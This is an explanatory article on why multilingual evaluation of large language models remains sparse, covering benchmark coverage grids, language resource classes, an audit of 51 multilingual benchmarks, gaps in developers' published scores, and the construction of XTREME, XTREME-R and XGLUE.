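# Why multilingual evaluation of large language models stays sparse, and what the gaps leave unmeasured

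## What does it mean for a language to be covered by a benchmark?

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to answer questions, translate, summarise or write code. That text is spread unevenly across languages. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, comes from twenty languages. A model may still write in many others, but how well it does so depends on the language and the task. Multilingual evaluation is the attempt to measure how well models perform in different languages. Its main tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers.

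Researchers and developers often say that a benchmark or a model covers some number of languages, but that number can mean several different things. Starting with a single score makes these meanings easier to distinguish.

### Tasks, models and languages

A score records how one model did at one task in one language, and changing any of the three requires a new measurement. *LITMUS (RE)AGENT* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gathers such scores from research papers. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model built for programming, scored 1.5 out of 100 on code generation in Nepali, and the translation model IndicTrans2 scored 51.6 in Sanskrit. The Nepali score does not directly show how DeepSeek-Coder-V2 would do on school mathematics in Nepali, or how a different model would do on the same programming problems.

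A cell here is one combination of task, model and language, and it either has a score or is empty. All the possible cells for a given set of tasks, models and languages form a grid. Here is a small grid with invented models and scores.

| Task | Model | Spanish | Swahili | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | A | 88 | 79 | empty |
| Question answering | B | 85 | empty | empty |
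| Translation from English | A | 61 | 54 | 33 |
| Translation from English | B | 63 | 55 | empty |
| Refusing harmful requests | A | 97 | empty | empty |
| Refusing harmful requests | B | empty | empty | empty |

Density is the share of a grid's cells that are filled. Nine of these eighteen cells hold a score, so the density of scores is 50%. We can also ignore the models and measure the share of task-language pairs that have a test. If tests exist only where at least one model has a score, six of the nine pairs have one, so the density of tests is 67%.

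Model B has no score for question answering in Swahili, but a test exists, and anyone with access to the model can run it. For question answering in Tigrinya, somebody would first have to write a test.

### What a test is made of

A dataset is a set of test items for one task, in one or more languages. XNLI, for example, consists of pairs of sentences in 15 languages, and the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A benchmark suite is a collection of datasets that people run and report together. XTREME (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) combines nine datasets, including XNLI, and spans 40 languages.

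The metric is the rule that turns answers into a number, and a 50 on one metric does not mean the same as a 50 on another. XNLI uses accuracy, the share of pairs the model gets right. For question answering, XTREME uses both exact match, which accepts only an answer identical to the reference, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The Sanskrit score above uses chrF++, which compares a translation with a human one by the characters and words they share.

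It also matters whether a test's items were translated into the language, usually from English, or natively authored, meaning written in it from the start. For XQuAD, one of the question-answering datasets in XTREME, professional translators put part of an English dataset into ten other languages. For TyDiQA, also in XTREME, people wrote the questions directly in each language without having seen the answers. TyDiQA's questions have about a third as much word overlap with the text as XQuAD's, so Hu and colleagues consider it the harder test.

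Translating a benchmark gives every language the same items, which makes scores easier to compare. But translation also leaves behind unnatural wording, known as translationese. Hu and colleagues note that such text has a less varied vocabulary than text composed in the language, so even a careful human translation may understate what a model can do. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, an audit of 51 multilingual benchmarks, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) add that translated items keep the assumptions of their English originals. Items written by native speakers are not necessarily locally relevant either. The audit's example is a set of factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, which native speakers can write without covering anything particular to their own community.

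### Fine-tuning and prompting

When XTREME appeared, testing a multilingual model took several steps. Developers first trained the model on unlabelled text in about a hundred languages. mBERT, one of the models Hu and colleagues tested, was trained on the Wikipedias of 104. This training gave a model some general grasp of the languages, but it could not yet do any particular task. Testers therefore fine-tuned it, continuing its training on labelled examples of the task, all in English (392,702 of them for XNLI). Then they ran it on test items in the other languages, in which it had received no labelled examples.

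This procedure is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, and its scores measure how much of a skill learned in English carries over to other languages. Hu and colleagues chose English because many tasks had training data in no other language, and because a model trained once in English can be tested in every language. They acknowledged that English is often not the best language to transfer from.

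Today testers mostly use prompting, which means giving a finished model the question, perhaps with some instructions, and marking its answer. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, lists scores obtained this way on Global-MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 42 languages. The page also calls these scores zero-shot, but here the term means that the prompt contains no worked examples. An XTREME model had been trained on thousands of them in English, so a zero-shot score from 2020 measures something different from one from 2026.

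Prompting makes a cell easier to fill because a new task needs test items but no training set. However, the score can also depend on choices such as the wording and language of the instructions. Anthropic, for example, ran its models at their maximum effort setting, so someone who uses a lower effort setting has, strictly speaking, no score for that configuration.

### Resource classes

People who write about these gaps usually identify the worse-off languages using a classification from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which serves as a stand-in for unlabelled text.

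| Class | Their name for it | Data available | Example | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost none | Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | Fijian | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
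| 4 | Underdogs | Text to rival class 5, less labelled data | Russian | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | English | 7 | 2.5 billion |

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. The languages of class 0 together have about a billion speakers. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, which had around 29 million native speakers, with Somali, which had 18 million. Dutch had two million Wikipedia articles, while Somali had 5,500. The catalogues held 69 items with Dutch data and two with Somali.

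Zamir and colleagues observe that Icelandic has few speakers but a strong presence on the web, while Saraiki and Kituba have millions of speakers and very little text online. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the resources available for them and found only a moderate correlation (0.46) between these scores and speaker numbers. Some of the mismatch comes from labelling. Malay has some 250 million speakers on the broadest count but scores 24, largely because researchers label most of the relevant data as Indonesian.

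The classes are six years old and rely heavily on Wikipedia. They put Afrikaans in class 3 and every other African language, including Swahili, in classes 0 to 2. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for revising them by the amount of text in web crawls, which is closer to what models now train on. Zamir and colleagues take a similar approach, with four tiers that range from at most 5 million words of web text to more than 100 billion. The old classes still predict fairly well which languages score higher. When Massoud and Ahmadi compared pairs of languages from different classes, the language in the higher class had the higher score in 96% of cases. But scores vary widely within a class, and those in class 0 range from 0 to 60.

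The term "low-resource" on its own is even vaguer. Massoud and Ahmadi found that researchers applied it, or a similar term, to 1,073 languages, the smallest with a few hundred speakers and the largest with over a billion. *MLAIRE* (2026) follows a common convention that groups classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as mid-resource, and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource.

### Four meanings of "covered"

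In the weakest sense, a model covers a language if its training data contained some text in that language. According to its model card, Google DeepMind's open model *Gemma 4 31B* covers more than 140 languages in this sense. The amount of text per language may be tiny, and for many models outsiders cannot check whether the training data included a given language at all. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked at eight releases of closed models and found that none disclosed the mix of languages in training.

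A developer may also list a language as supported. This is a claim about what users can expect, with no common standard for making it. The Gemma card mentions support for over 140 languages near the top and "out-of-the-box support" for more than 35 further down. Anthropic's page says Claude works in most world languages that use standard Unicode characters.

The Gemma card reports one multilingual text score, 88.4% on the MMMLU test, with no breakdown by language. Anthropic gives figures for 15 languages, including English, on a single test and advises developers to test whichever languages they need. That seems to be good advice, but it leaves the other combinations of language and test to the customer. Across the field, far more languages are listed for models than are included in benchmarks. Massoud and Ahmadi found 29% of the languages they studied on the list of at least one of eleven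 multilingual models, but only 2.6% in at least one of nine multilingual benchmarks. They left out benchmarks built for a single language family, so the true share with some test is higher, though hardly by enough to close the gap.

Saying that a benchmark tests a language usually means only that at least one of its tasks does. Hu and colleagues say that XTREME covers a language if a single task has "gold standard data" in that language, and they call the suite only a glimpse of what a model can do across languages. Gold standard data normally means items whose answers people have written or checked. But the only one of XTREME's nine datasets that includes all 40 languages was labelled automatically. That dataset asks models to find the names of people, places and organisations in Wikipedia sentences, and a language could count as covered because of it alone.

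Users want to know whether anyone has tested the model on the tasks they need. A health service in Malawi that is considering an assistant in Chichewa, for example, cannot rely on English scores, because, according to Zamir and colleagues, fewer than 4% of Malawians speak English. Even if Chichewa were in the training data, on the developer's list of supported languages and in a translation benchmark, the service would still not know whether the model gives sound advice about a feverish child or recognises a dangerous request. Uppadhyay and colleagues hold that supporting a language requires evidence that the system works in ways that matter to its users, in their own setting. Most claims of coverage lack that evidence.

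### How large the whole grid is

Nobody knows exactly how many languages there are. Our World in Data, drawing on the 2026 edition of the catalogue Ethnologue, gives over 7,000 living ones, and a linguist writing in SAPIENS offers a rough range of 7,000 to 8,000. Uppadhyay and colleagues sort existing tests into 15 categories of task, such as translation, coding, safety and instruction following. Taking the lower figure for languages,

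7,000 languages × 15 task categories = 105,000 cells,

and this is before counting any model. With the 23 recent model releases that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined, the total passes 2.4 million. The categories are also broad. "Question answering and knowledge" takes in both medicine and football, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other.

Nobody is trying to test every task in every language, and there are good reasons not to. Some languages have only a handful of speakers left. Others have no settled written form, so a written test would measure something nobody does. Many people also use different languages for different purposes, and a Warlpiri speaker who writes software probably does so in English. A missing test of medical questions in Somali matters more than a missing test of code generation in Warlpiri, which may harm nobody.

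Low density is therefore a problem only to the extent that the empty cells matter. How much a cell matters depends on how many people would rely on the model for that task in that language, what happens to them when it is wrong, and how much the filled cells nearby already reveal. A gap in Portuguese is less worrying when the model scores well in Spanish and Italian than a gap with no results near it. Current use is a poor guide to which cells matter, because people tend not to use a model that works badly in their language, and the low usage then makes the cell look unimportant.

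## How much of the task, model and language space has been measured?

Researchers have built tests for perhaps 1–2% of those 105,000 combinations of task and language, and developers publish scores on only a small fraction of these tests. The best evidence for both claims is an audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues at Microsoft Research India, drafted in April 2026 and revised in October. Some of its figures contradict one another, so it matters how the team calculated them.

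### How the audit counts tests

The team collected 51 public benchmarks by searching the literature, leaderboards and community repositories. Twenty-two of these are suites or mixtures that bundle existing datasets, so some datasets could be counted twice. XQuAD, for example, is listed both on its own and as part of XTREME. The team therefore split every benchmark into its datasets and counted each pair of dataset and language, such as XQuAD in Greek, only once, however many suites include it.

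The language model Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the datasets and their languages from each benchmark's paper. It also labelled whether the items were translations, whether native speakers had worked on them and whether the content reflected the local culture, and gave a confidence level and a supporting passage for each label. People then checked the results against the papers and repositories and corrected errors. The language families and scripts came from Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, and the resource classes from Joshi and colleagues. The data are on a public dashboard that users can search by language.

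The audit found 242 datasets in 219 languages, with about 2,430 pairs. If every dataset existed in every one of these languages, there would be

242 datasets × 219 languages = 52,998 pairs,

so the density of tests in this grid is about 4.6%. The average dataset covers ten languages.

Density is lower still in the grid of 7,000 languages and 15 task categories. Each pair belongs to roughly one category, so 2,430 pairs can fill at most 2.3% of the 105,000 cells. Many pairs share a cell, as when several datasets test sentiment analysis in Hindi, so the actual share is lower. An estimate based on the audit's typical number of task categories per language is a little over 1%.

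The audit is a sample, so these densities are somewhat too low for the field as a whole. Fifteen of the 51 benchmarks concern Indian languages, probably partly because of where the team works. Only four are labelled safety benchmarks, whereas Mustafa and Wu, in a review of multilingual safety testing, found 27 published between 2019 and 2026. One benchmark, MMTEB, is listed as having 550 tasks, more than twice the audit's total number of datasets, so the team cannot have counted all of them separately. Even if the team missed four filled cells for each one it found, about 88% of the grid would be empty.

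### Which languages have tests

The 219 languages are about 3% of the world's total, close to the share that Massoud and Ahmadi found with a different set of benchmarks. Uppadhyay and colleagues count 62 languages in sub-Saharan Africa, 45 in Europe, 43 in South Asia, 22 in Southeast Asia, 14 in the Americas and two in Oceania, which has more than 1,400 living languages.

Africa's lead comes largely from projects devoted to its languages, such as AfroBench and IrokoBench. However, each African language appears in fewer datasets than each European one, on average about nine compared with about 15. Languages of the Americas average fewer than two.

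The tested languages are also unevenly spread across families and scripts. Eighty-three of them, or 38%, belong to the Indo-European family, which includes English and Hindi, while three belong to the Austroasiatic family, which includes Vietnamese and Khmer. Latin script accounts for 118 languages and Ethiopic script for two. Script matters because models process text in short chunks called tokens, and text in some scripts breaks into many more tokens than text in others. A model may perform badly in a script that needs more tokens, and tests in Latin script would not reveal this.

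Coverage drops sharply below class 2 of the original resource classes. The audit includes all 28 languages that Joshi and colleagues put in class 3 and 17 of the 19 in class 2, but only about a third of class 1 and 3% of class 0. It has more languages than the original in the top two classes, with 21 rather than 18 in class 4 and ten rather than seven in class 5. This is most likely because some benchmarks list varieties of one language separately, such as Chinese in its simplified and traditional scripts. If so, the audit covers slightly fewer than 219 distinct languages.

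### Many tasks for a few languages

About 65% of the audited languages belong to classes 0 and 1, which have few resources, but tests for such languages cover few tasks. The 160 languages of classes 0 to 2 typically have tests in one to three of the 15 task categories, all from a single benchmark, while the ten languages of class 5 have tests in a median of 14.

In the table below, the third column gives the average number of dataset–language pairs per language in each class. The remaining columns give the share of each class's pairs that belong to each kind of task.

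| Class | Languages | Datasets per language | Translation | Sentiment and classification | Mathematics and reasoning | Coding | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 3 | 29% | 25% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 76 | 8 | 18% | 13% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 17 | 20 | 16% | 12% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 28 | 17 | 14% | 7% | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 4 | 21 | 20 | 9% | 7% | 8% | 5% | 9% |
| 5 | 10 | 36 | 8% | 8% | 11% | 8% | 7% |

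For a language in class 0, more than half of the testing is translation or sorting texts by sentiment or topic, which were standard tasks long before chatbots existed. Classes 0 and 1 together contain 143 languages but have only about eight pairs for coding. A good score in one of these languages usually means that a model can translate sentences into or out of it, or tell a positive review from a negative one, so it is weak evidence that the model can follow a complicated instruction.

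Class 2 does not fit the pattern, because its languages average about 20 datasets each, as many as those of class 4 and slightly more than those of class 3. Swahili, like Hindi, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, appears in at least 19 of the 51 benchmarks. Uppadhyay and colleagues call this group high-resource, but the 2020 scale puts Swahili in class 2 or below. The thin testing that they attribute to all 160 low-resource languages therefore mainly affects the 143 in classes 0 and 1. Testing is uneven even there, since an average of eight datasets in class 1 is hard to reconcile with one to three tasks unless a few languages have far more datasets than the rest.

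Research communities have built tests for several of these languages, which have now been tested about as much as languages with far more text online. This exception is encouraging because, although a lack of web text makes testing harder, it does not determine how much testing a language gets.

### Two figures that need correcting

In the October version, Uppadhyay and colleagues write that 48 of the 219 languages appear in only one dataset. They give the share as 37% in one place and 36% in another, but 48 out of 219 is 22%.

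The April draft explains the mismatch. In it, Uppadhyay and colleagues count 82 languages (37%) that appear in only one *benchmark*, and a chart shows 48 languages (22%) that appear in only one *dataset*. The team seems to have switched from benchmarks to datasets when revising, and updated the count but not the percentage.

The 37% is the share of languages that only one benchmark covers, and the 22% is the share that only one dataset covers. At least 34 languages count towards the first figure but not the second, because they appear in several datasets that all belong to the same benchmark. If a language's only dataset contains faulty items, or if a model saw those items in training (which the audit also investigates), no other dataset exists to reveal the problem.

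The other doubtful figure is the paper's total of roughly 25 dataset–language pairs for safety tests, which check, for example, whether a model refuses dangerous requests or produces abusive text. Class 5 alone accounts for about 25, or 7% of its 359 pairs. Adding the other classes gives about 100, and the chart of tasks by region adds up to 104. The most likely explanation is that the class 5 count was mistaken for the total across all languages.

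Safety testing is therefore about four times as common as the paper states, but it is still scarce for low-resource languages. Classes 0 to 2 have roughly 18 safety pairs for 160 languages, so most of those languages have none. Europe has 51 of the 104 safety pairs. South Asia has only four among its 636 pairs of all kinds, and Central Asia, the Americas and Oceania have none. Including the benchmarks that the audit missed would raise these numbers, but perhaps not by much for the lowest-resource languages, because Mustafa and Wu conclude that most safety benchmarks still serve high-resource, English-dominated settings.

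### More datasets, mostly in the same languages

This scarcity persists despite much activity. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 2,024 papers presenting labelled datasets in languages other than English, out of 370,000 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and 2024. A language model screened the abstracts, and people reviewed the papers that remained.

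This is a count of papers, and it overlaps only partly with the audit. Wu and colleagues excluded machine translation datasets, which make up the largest share of the audit's class 0 tests, and datasets that include images or sound. Among the papers they counted, the number with more than 100,000 examples rose from 104 in 2021 to 304 in 2024, and the number with between 1,000 and 10,000 rose from 72 to 228.

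Although Wu and colleagues excluded English-only benchmarks, English is still the most frequent language in their collection, with nearly 1,000 appearances. Many datasets pair it with another language. Chinese, Spanish, French and German also rank near the top.

This kind of growth leaves most of the grid empty, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose researchers publish a hundred new datasets, each in English and four other languages drawn from the twenty largest. That adds 500 dataset–language pairs but no new languages. Now suppose another team publishes a single translation dataset in 200 languages. The number of languages with a test rises sharply, but each newly covered language has only one task. Researchers do a good deal of both, but neither gives a language like Tigrinya a broad set of tests.

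In the audit, datasets written from scratch cover about seven languages on average, and translated ones about sixteen. Wu and colleagues found that 61.4% of the benchmarks in their collection involved no translation, so much of the growth probably came from datasets with few languages. They also found that teams in China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States account for at least 40% of the total. Those teams may have started with languages they speak or can easily hire people for, although the count does not establish their motives.

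The mix of tasks has also changed. Text classification remained the most common task throughout the four years, but question answering and reading comprehension grew quickly and named entity recognition declined. When researchers turn to a new task, every language starts with no tests for it, including languages that had finally obtained a dataset for the old one. Well-resourced languages tend to get the new tests first, as the table's coding and mathematics columns suggest. Some new datasets must also replace old ones that models have mastered or memorised, which keeps a cell usable but doesn't fill an empty one.

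Even where evaluation data exists, it covers a narrow range of subjects. News supplies 17% of the material in Wu and colleagues' collection, social media 13.3% and Wikipedia 9.6%, while health accounts for 4.5% and law for 3.8%.

### What developers report

Outsiders can use a score only if somebody makes it public. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Fifteen of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and eight were closed. The team put five yes-or-no questions to each release:

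- Does it disclose the mix of languages in the training data?
- Does it report any multilingual test?
- Does it list the languages tested?
- Does it name a method for detecting test items in the training data?
- Does it report what that method found?

Open-weight releases averaged 2.47 points out of five, and closed ones averaged 0.75. Eight of the 23 releases reported no multilingual test. Eleven of the fifteen open-weight releases listed the languages tested, compared with one of the eight closed ones.

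The releases also have few tests in common. In Uppadhyay and colleagues' table of releases against datasets, 93% of the cells were empty. The three most common datasets, INCLUDE (knowledge), FLORES-200 (translation) and MGSM (mathematics), each appeared in only four of the 23 reports. Native-language benchmarks such as AfroBench, IrokoBench and MILU hardly appeared.

The 93% figure probably understates how much developers leave unreported. If 7% of the entries are filled, the average dataset appears in 1.6 of the 23 releases. That average is implausibly high for all 242 datasets in the audit, since the most popular ones appear in only four releases, so the table presumably includes only datasets that at least one release used. The table also doesn't separate results by language. A single average over fourteen languages fills the same entry as fourteen separate scores, though the average can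 hide a very poor result in one language.

Safety results are even rarer, with only four of the 23 releases reporting a multilingual safety evaluation (Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The two Claude models are closed, so a company can keep its training data private and still test more widely than most. Results for the Aya family of open models cover multilingual datasets in 23 to 70 languages, depending on the model, which shows that broad reporting is feasible.

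Developers of closed models still say little about their training data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not disclose training data or methods for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says it evaluated Claude Opus 5 on multilingual work, as well as software engineering, healthcare and other areas.

Model announcements tend to lead with abilities other than multilingual performance. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has sections on coding, cybersecurity, and science and engineering, but none on languages. This omission is weak evidence about what the company measured, because it publishes its scores by language on a separate page for developers.

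OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, which is available in Swahili, opens with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (abstract reasoning) and 100% on ExploitBench (attacks on software). A reader of the Swahili version learns from these scores that the model is very capable, but not whether it is equally capable when prompted in Swahili.

OpenAI worked with outside researchers to test GPT-4o, released in 2024, in five African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. They translated two popular benchmarks and wrote a small new reading test for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. OpenAI reported that the model had narrowed the performance gap between these languages and English. The work covered only a few languages, but it shows that a developer can commission tests where none exist.

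Outsiders supply some of the scores that developers leave out. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) describes a public, automatically updated leaderboard that tests models in up to 200 languages. It covers translation, question answering, mathematics and reasoning, so it adds scores for many languages but only on a limited set of tasks.

### Why the reports are thin

Some scores are missing because a few developers do not aim to support many languages. Kimi K2.5, for example, is one of the 23 models in the audit, and its developers describe it as "very English centric". They have little reason to publish a Yoruba score, and its absence does not mislead anyone.

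The field also lacks an agreed way of reporting evaluations. According to Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, researchers at Google and the AI company Cohere found that evaluation practices still lack "consistent adoption". For example, the Indian model Sarvam was trained on 22 Indian languages, but its developers report results mainly from a newly introduced benchmark, with another language model grading the answers. They give no results on more widely used tests, which makes it hard to compare Sarvam with other models. Uppadhyay and colleagues propose a standard evaluation card that would list the datasets used for each language.

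Missing tests partly explain why developers report so little. For instruction following in the languages of class 0, the whole audit contains only about two dataset–language pairs. But missing tests cannot account for the 93%, because every dataset in that table exists and developers could run more of them. The leaderboard with 200 languages is further evidence of this. For translation and exam-style questions, at least, a lack of tests is seldom the obstacle.

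The other explanations are inferences. Companies may lead with coding and science because the customers who pay most care about them. They may leave out a language such as Amharic because critics could quote a poor score, while few people notice the omission. Wu and colleagues found that universities build most multilingual benchmarks, and they suspect a gap between this research and practical use. That gap might be why product teams overlook the results. Commercial secrecy could explain why closed developers do not disclose their mix of training languages, but it is a weaker excuse for withholding test scores, which reveal much less about how a company built its model.

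Developers may also measure far more than they publish. An empty entry in the audit's table means only that no score appeared in the release documents. If companies already have scores for dozens of languages, they could fill much of the model axis by publishing them, but someone would still need to write most of the tests for the 143 languages in classes 0 and 1.

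## Why do XTREME, XTREME-R, XGLUE and HELM leave so many combinations untested?

XTREME, XTREME-R and XGLUE, three multilingual suites from 2020 and 2021, leave more than half of their combinations of task and language untested, even though benchmark suites are meant to cover many tasks or languages at once. These three relied largely on existing datasets, each of which came with its own list of languages. HELM, a Stanford suite from 2022, ran almost every model on almost every core test, but only in English.

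### Counting the cells

*XTREME-R* (Ruder, Constant and colleagues, 2021) extended XTREME from 40 languages and nine tasks to 50 languages and ten tasks. *XGLUE* (Liang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), developed at Microsoft at about the same time as XTREME, combined 11 tasks in 19 languages. Each task in these suites is a single dataset, and the table shows how many of the suite's languages each dataset includes.

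| Task | XTREME | XTREME-R | XGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in a sentence (NER) | 40 | 47 | 4 |
| Labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on (POS) | 33 | 37 | 18 |
| Matching a sentence to its translation (Tatoeba) | 33 | 38 | – |
| Inference between two sentences (XNLI) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Questions about a passage (XQuAD) | 11 | 11 | – |
| Questions about a passage (TyDiQA) | 9 | 9 | – |
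| Questions about a passage (MLQA) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Recognising paraphrases (PAWS-X) | 7 | – | 4 |
| Finding translated sentences in two collections (BUCC) | 5 | – | – |
| Choosing the likelier cause or effect (XCOPA) | – | 11 | – |
| Finding answers in any language (LAReQA) | – | 11 | – |
| Linking a name to its description (Mewsli-X) | – | 11 | – |
| Six search, advertising and news tasks | – | – | 29 in all |

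Adding up each column gives the number of filled cells, and so the density of tests in each suite.

XTREME: 40 + 33 + 33 + 15 + 11 + 9 + 7 + 7 + 5 = 160 of 360 cells (44%)

XTREME-R: 47 + 37 + 38 + 15 + 11 + 9 + 7 + 11 + 11 + 11 = 197 of 500 cells (39%)

XGLUE: 4 + 18 + 15 + 7 + 4 + 29 = 77 of 209 cells (37%)

These figures are approximate because the papers' tables disagree slightly. Hu and colleagues also list the number of datasets for each language, and those counts add up to 156. But they report Tatoeba results for 36 languages, while their overview gives 33. The density of XTREME is therefore between 43% and 45%.

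Most of the filled cells in the two XTREME suites are in the first three rows of the table. Without those three tasks, XTREME has tests in 54 of 240 cells (23%) and XTREME-R in 75 of 350 (21%). Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* that no other task in XTREME-R covers more than 15 languages. The three tasks are useful to linguists and to people who build search tools, but people rarely ask a chatbot to label the verbs in a sentence. For tasks closer to what people now do with language models, such as answering a question, about four cells in five are empty.

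Counting the tested combinations gives each the same weight, even though some have very little data or data from only one kind of text. The part-of-speech test sets in XTREME range from 47 to 20,436 sentences. Choenni and colleagues note that the Yoruba and Wolof data for this task come entirely from the Bible, while a commonly used English set covers nine kinds of writing.

Density also does not reflect tasks that a suite leaves out. XTREME and XTREME-R have no writing tasks. This was a reasonable choice, because the models of the time were mostly built to analyse text, but even a full row in XTREME would not show whether a model can compose a letter in that language. XGLUE has two writing tasks. One, in six languages, is to write a question that a passage answers, and the other, in five, is to write a headline for a news article.

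### How the selection rules produce the pattern

Hu and colleagues chose XTREME's official tests from existing datasets. They wanted tasks on which models still fell short of human performance in other languages, and they preferred datasets that covered many languages. The licence had to let researchers use and redistribute the data, and researchers had to be able to train a model on the task in less than a day on a single GPU.

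The GPU rule probably excluded few languages. Developers trained a model only once, in English, so training time didn't depend on the number of languages. The rule favoured tasks with modest training sets, and Hu and colleagues adopted it partly to help people with little computing power who work on low-resource languages. The effect of the licence rule is harder to judge, because the paper does not list the rejected datasets.

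The rules for choosing languages shaped the grid more. Hu and colleagues wanted languages with enough text for a model to learn from. They used Wikipedia size as a proxy and considered only the languages with the 100 largest Wikipedias as of December 2019. This was practical because the leading models of the time had already been trained on those languages, but it excluded almost all of the roughly 6,900 languages that the paper mentions in its first sentence.

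From the eligible hundred, the team first took every language that appeared in at least three of the nine datasets. This produced 19 languages, most of them Indo-European or major world languages. The team then added 21 languages from less represented families, each of which had to appear in at least one dataset. The two steps guarantee only

(19 × 3) + (21 × 1) = 78 cells,

or 22% of the grid. The other 82 filled cells exist because many languages happen to appear in more datasets than the rules required.

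Hu and colleagues also tried to include at least two languages from each family. That made the suite more varied than one chosen by size alone, but families vary widely in how many languages they contain. Niger-Congo has some 1,500 languages, and the suite includes only two of them, Swahili and Yoruba. Indo-European languages fill 16 of the 40 places.

Among the languages included in XTREME, those with more text often don't have more tests. Dutch had almost two million Wikipedia articles and appears in three of the nine datasets, while Hindi had 130,000 articles and appears in six, including XNLI, XQuAD and MLQA, which all omit Dutch. Once a language was eligible, its number of tests depended on how many datasets already covered it, and the builders of each dataset had chosen languages separately and for their own purposes.

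As a result, the datasets overlap unevenly. English is the only language in all nine of XTREME's tasks. German and Chinese are in eight, and Burmese is in one.

The number of languages in a dataset is also only a rough guide to how much it reveals about a model. Choenni and colleagues compared the grammatical features of the languages in each dataset and found that TyDiQA's nine languages differ from one another much more than XNLI's 15 do. Benchmark designers who wanted only to cover as many combinations of task and language as possible would choose XNLI, although TyDiQA may better show how a model handles unfamiliar grammar.

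### New datasets can be narrow too

Reusing old datasets cannot be the whole explanation, because XGLUE is even sparser than XTREME, although six of its 11 tasks were created for it. The five tasks that reuse existing data have tests for 48 of 95 task-language combinations (51%), while the six new ones have tests for 29 of 114 (25%).

Liang, Duan and colleagues drew the new tasks, which include judging whether an advertisement suits a search query, ranking web pages and sorting news articles by topic, from a commercial search engine and a commercial news website. These tasks are more practical than labelling parts of speech, and their test sets are large, with about 10,000 examples in each language. People labelled nearly all the examples, but an automatic system with just over 80% accuracy supplied the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese questions for one task.

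But the six tasks together cover only eight languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Chinese. The other eleven languages in XGLUE, including Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese, appear in none of them. English, German, Spanish and French account for 40 of the suite's 77 filled cells, while Swahili has a single test, XNLI. The paper does not explain this choice of languages. My best guess from the list is that a company has most of its labelled search data in the markets where it does most business.

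Some combinations are untested by choice. PAWS-X has a Chinese test set, and Chinese is one of XGLUE's 19 languages, but Liang, Duan and colleagues used only the English, Spanish, French and German parts. Coverage of the same task can also differ widely between suites. For finding names, XGLUE uses older datasets in four languages, whereas XTREME uses automatically labelled Wikipedia data in 40. A developer who wants higher-quality labels may therefore have to accept far fewer languages.

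### Why density fell when XTREME grew

XTREME-R added ten languages to XTREME: Azerbaijani, Cusco Quechua, Gujarati, Haitian Creole, Lithuanian, Polish, Punjabi, Romanian, Ukrainian and Wolof. The share of language-dataset combinations with a test fell from 44% to 39% because the new languages appear in fewer datasets. By Ruder and colleagues' count, the original 40 languages have tests in 175 of their 400 combinations, which is still 44%, while the ten new ones have tests in 23 of 100.

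Each new language adds ten cells to the grid, but a cell is filled only if the task's dataset already includes that language or someone builds a test for it. The language lists of XNLI, XQuAD, MLQA and TyDiQA were already fixed and included none of the ten new languages. LAReQA uses the same languages as XQuAD, so it didn't cover them either. At least half the cells in every new row therefore had to stay empty.

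Even a language with plenty of text can be missing from most of the datasets. Polish had 1.44 million Wikipedia articles, more than Arabic, but appears in four of the ten datasets, while Arabic appears in nine. Wolof had about 2,000 articles and appears in one. Its inclusion suggests that Ruder and colleagues had loosened the old rule about large Wikipedias, but Wolof, which badly needed testing, is still missing from the other nine datasets. The researchers acknowledge that languages of Africa and the Americas remain poorly represented, which they attribute to a lack of labelled datasets.

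Building a dataset specially for the suite helped a little. For Mewsli-X, Ruder and colleagues took names from Wikinews articles and asked models to find the right description for each among a million candidates. They added Polish, Romanian and Ukrainian, three of the suite's new languages, to an earlier version of the dataset, which gave each of them an extra test. But Mewsli-X has test items in only 11 languages.

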